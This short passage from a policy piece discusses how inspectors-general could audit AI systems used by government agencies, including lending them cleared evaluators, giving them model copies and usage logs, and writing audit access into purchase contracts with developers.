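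Inspectors-general can enter an agency and read its files, but they have published little evidence that they can test a model. AI evaluators know how to test models but seldom have clearance to enter an agency. Governments could lend cleared staff from their AI institutes to the inspectors-general, who would direct the work and report on it. The inspectors would also need a copy of each system to test, and logs of which officer used it and what it recommended.

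If a private developer supplied the model, the agency could cite national security, the developer could cite trade secrets, and each could refer the overseer to the other. Agencies can prevent this by writing the overseer's access into the purchase contract. Horsley recommends building in support for independent oversight now, while the agencies are still early in adopting AI. These contracts could adopt a rule that Wills and Buckland cite from South Africa's law on public audits. The auditor-general can demand information from someone under a duty of secrecy, and handing it over does not breach that duty.
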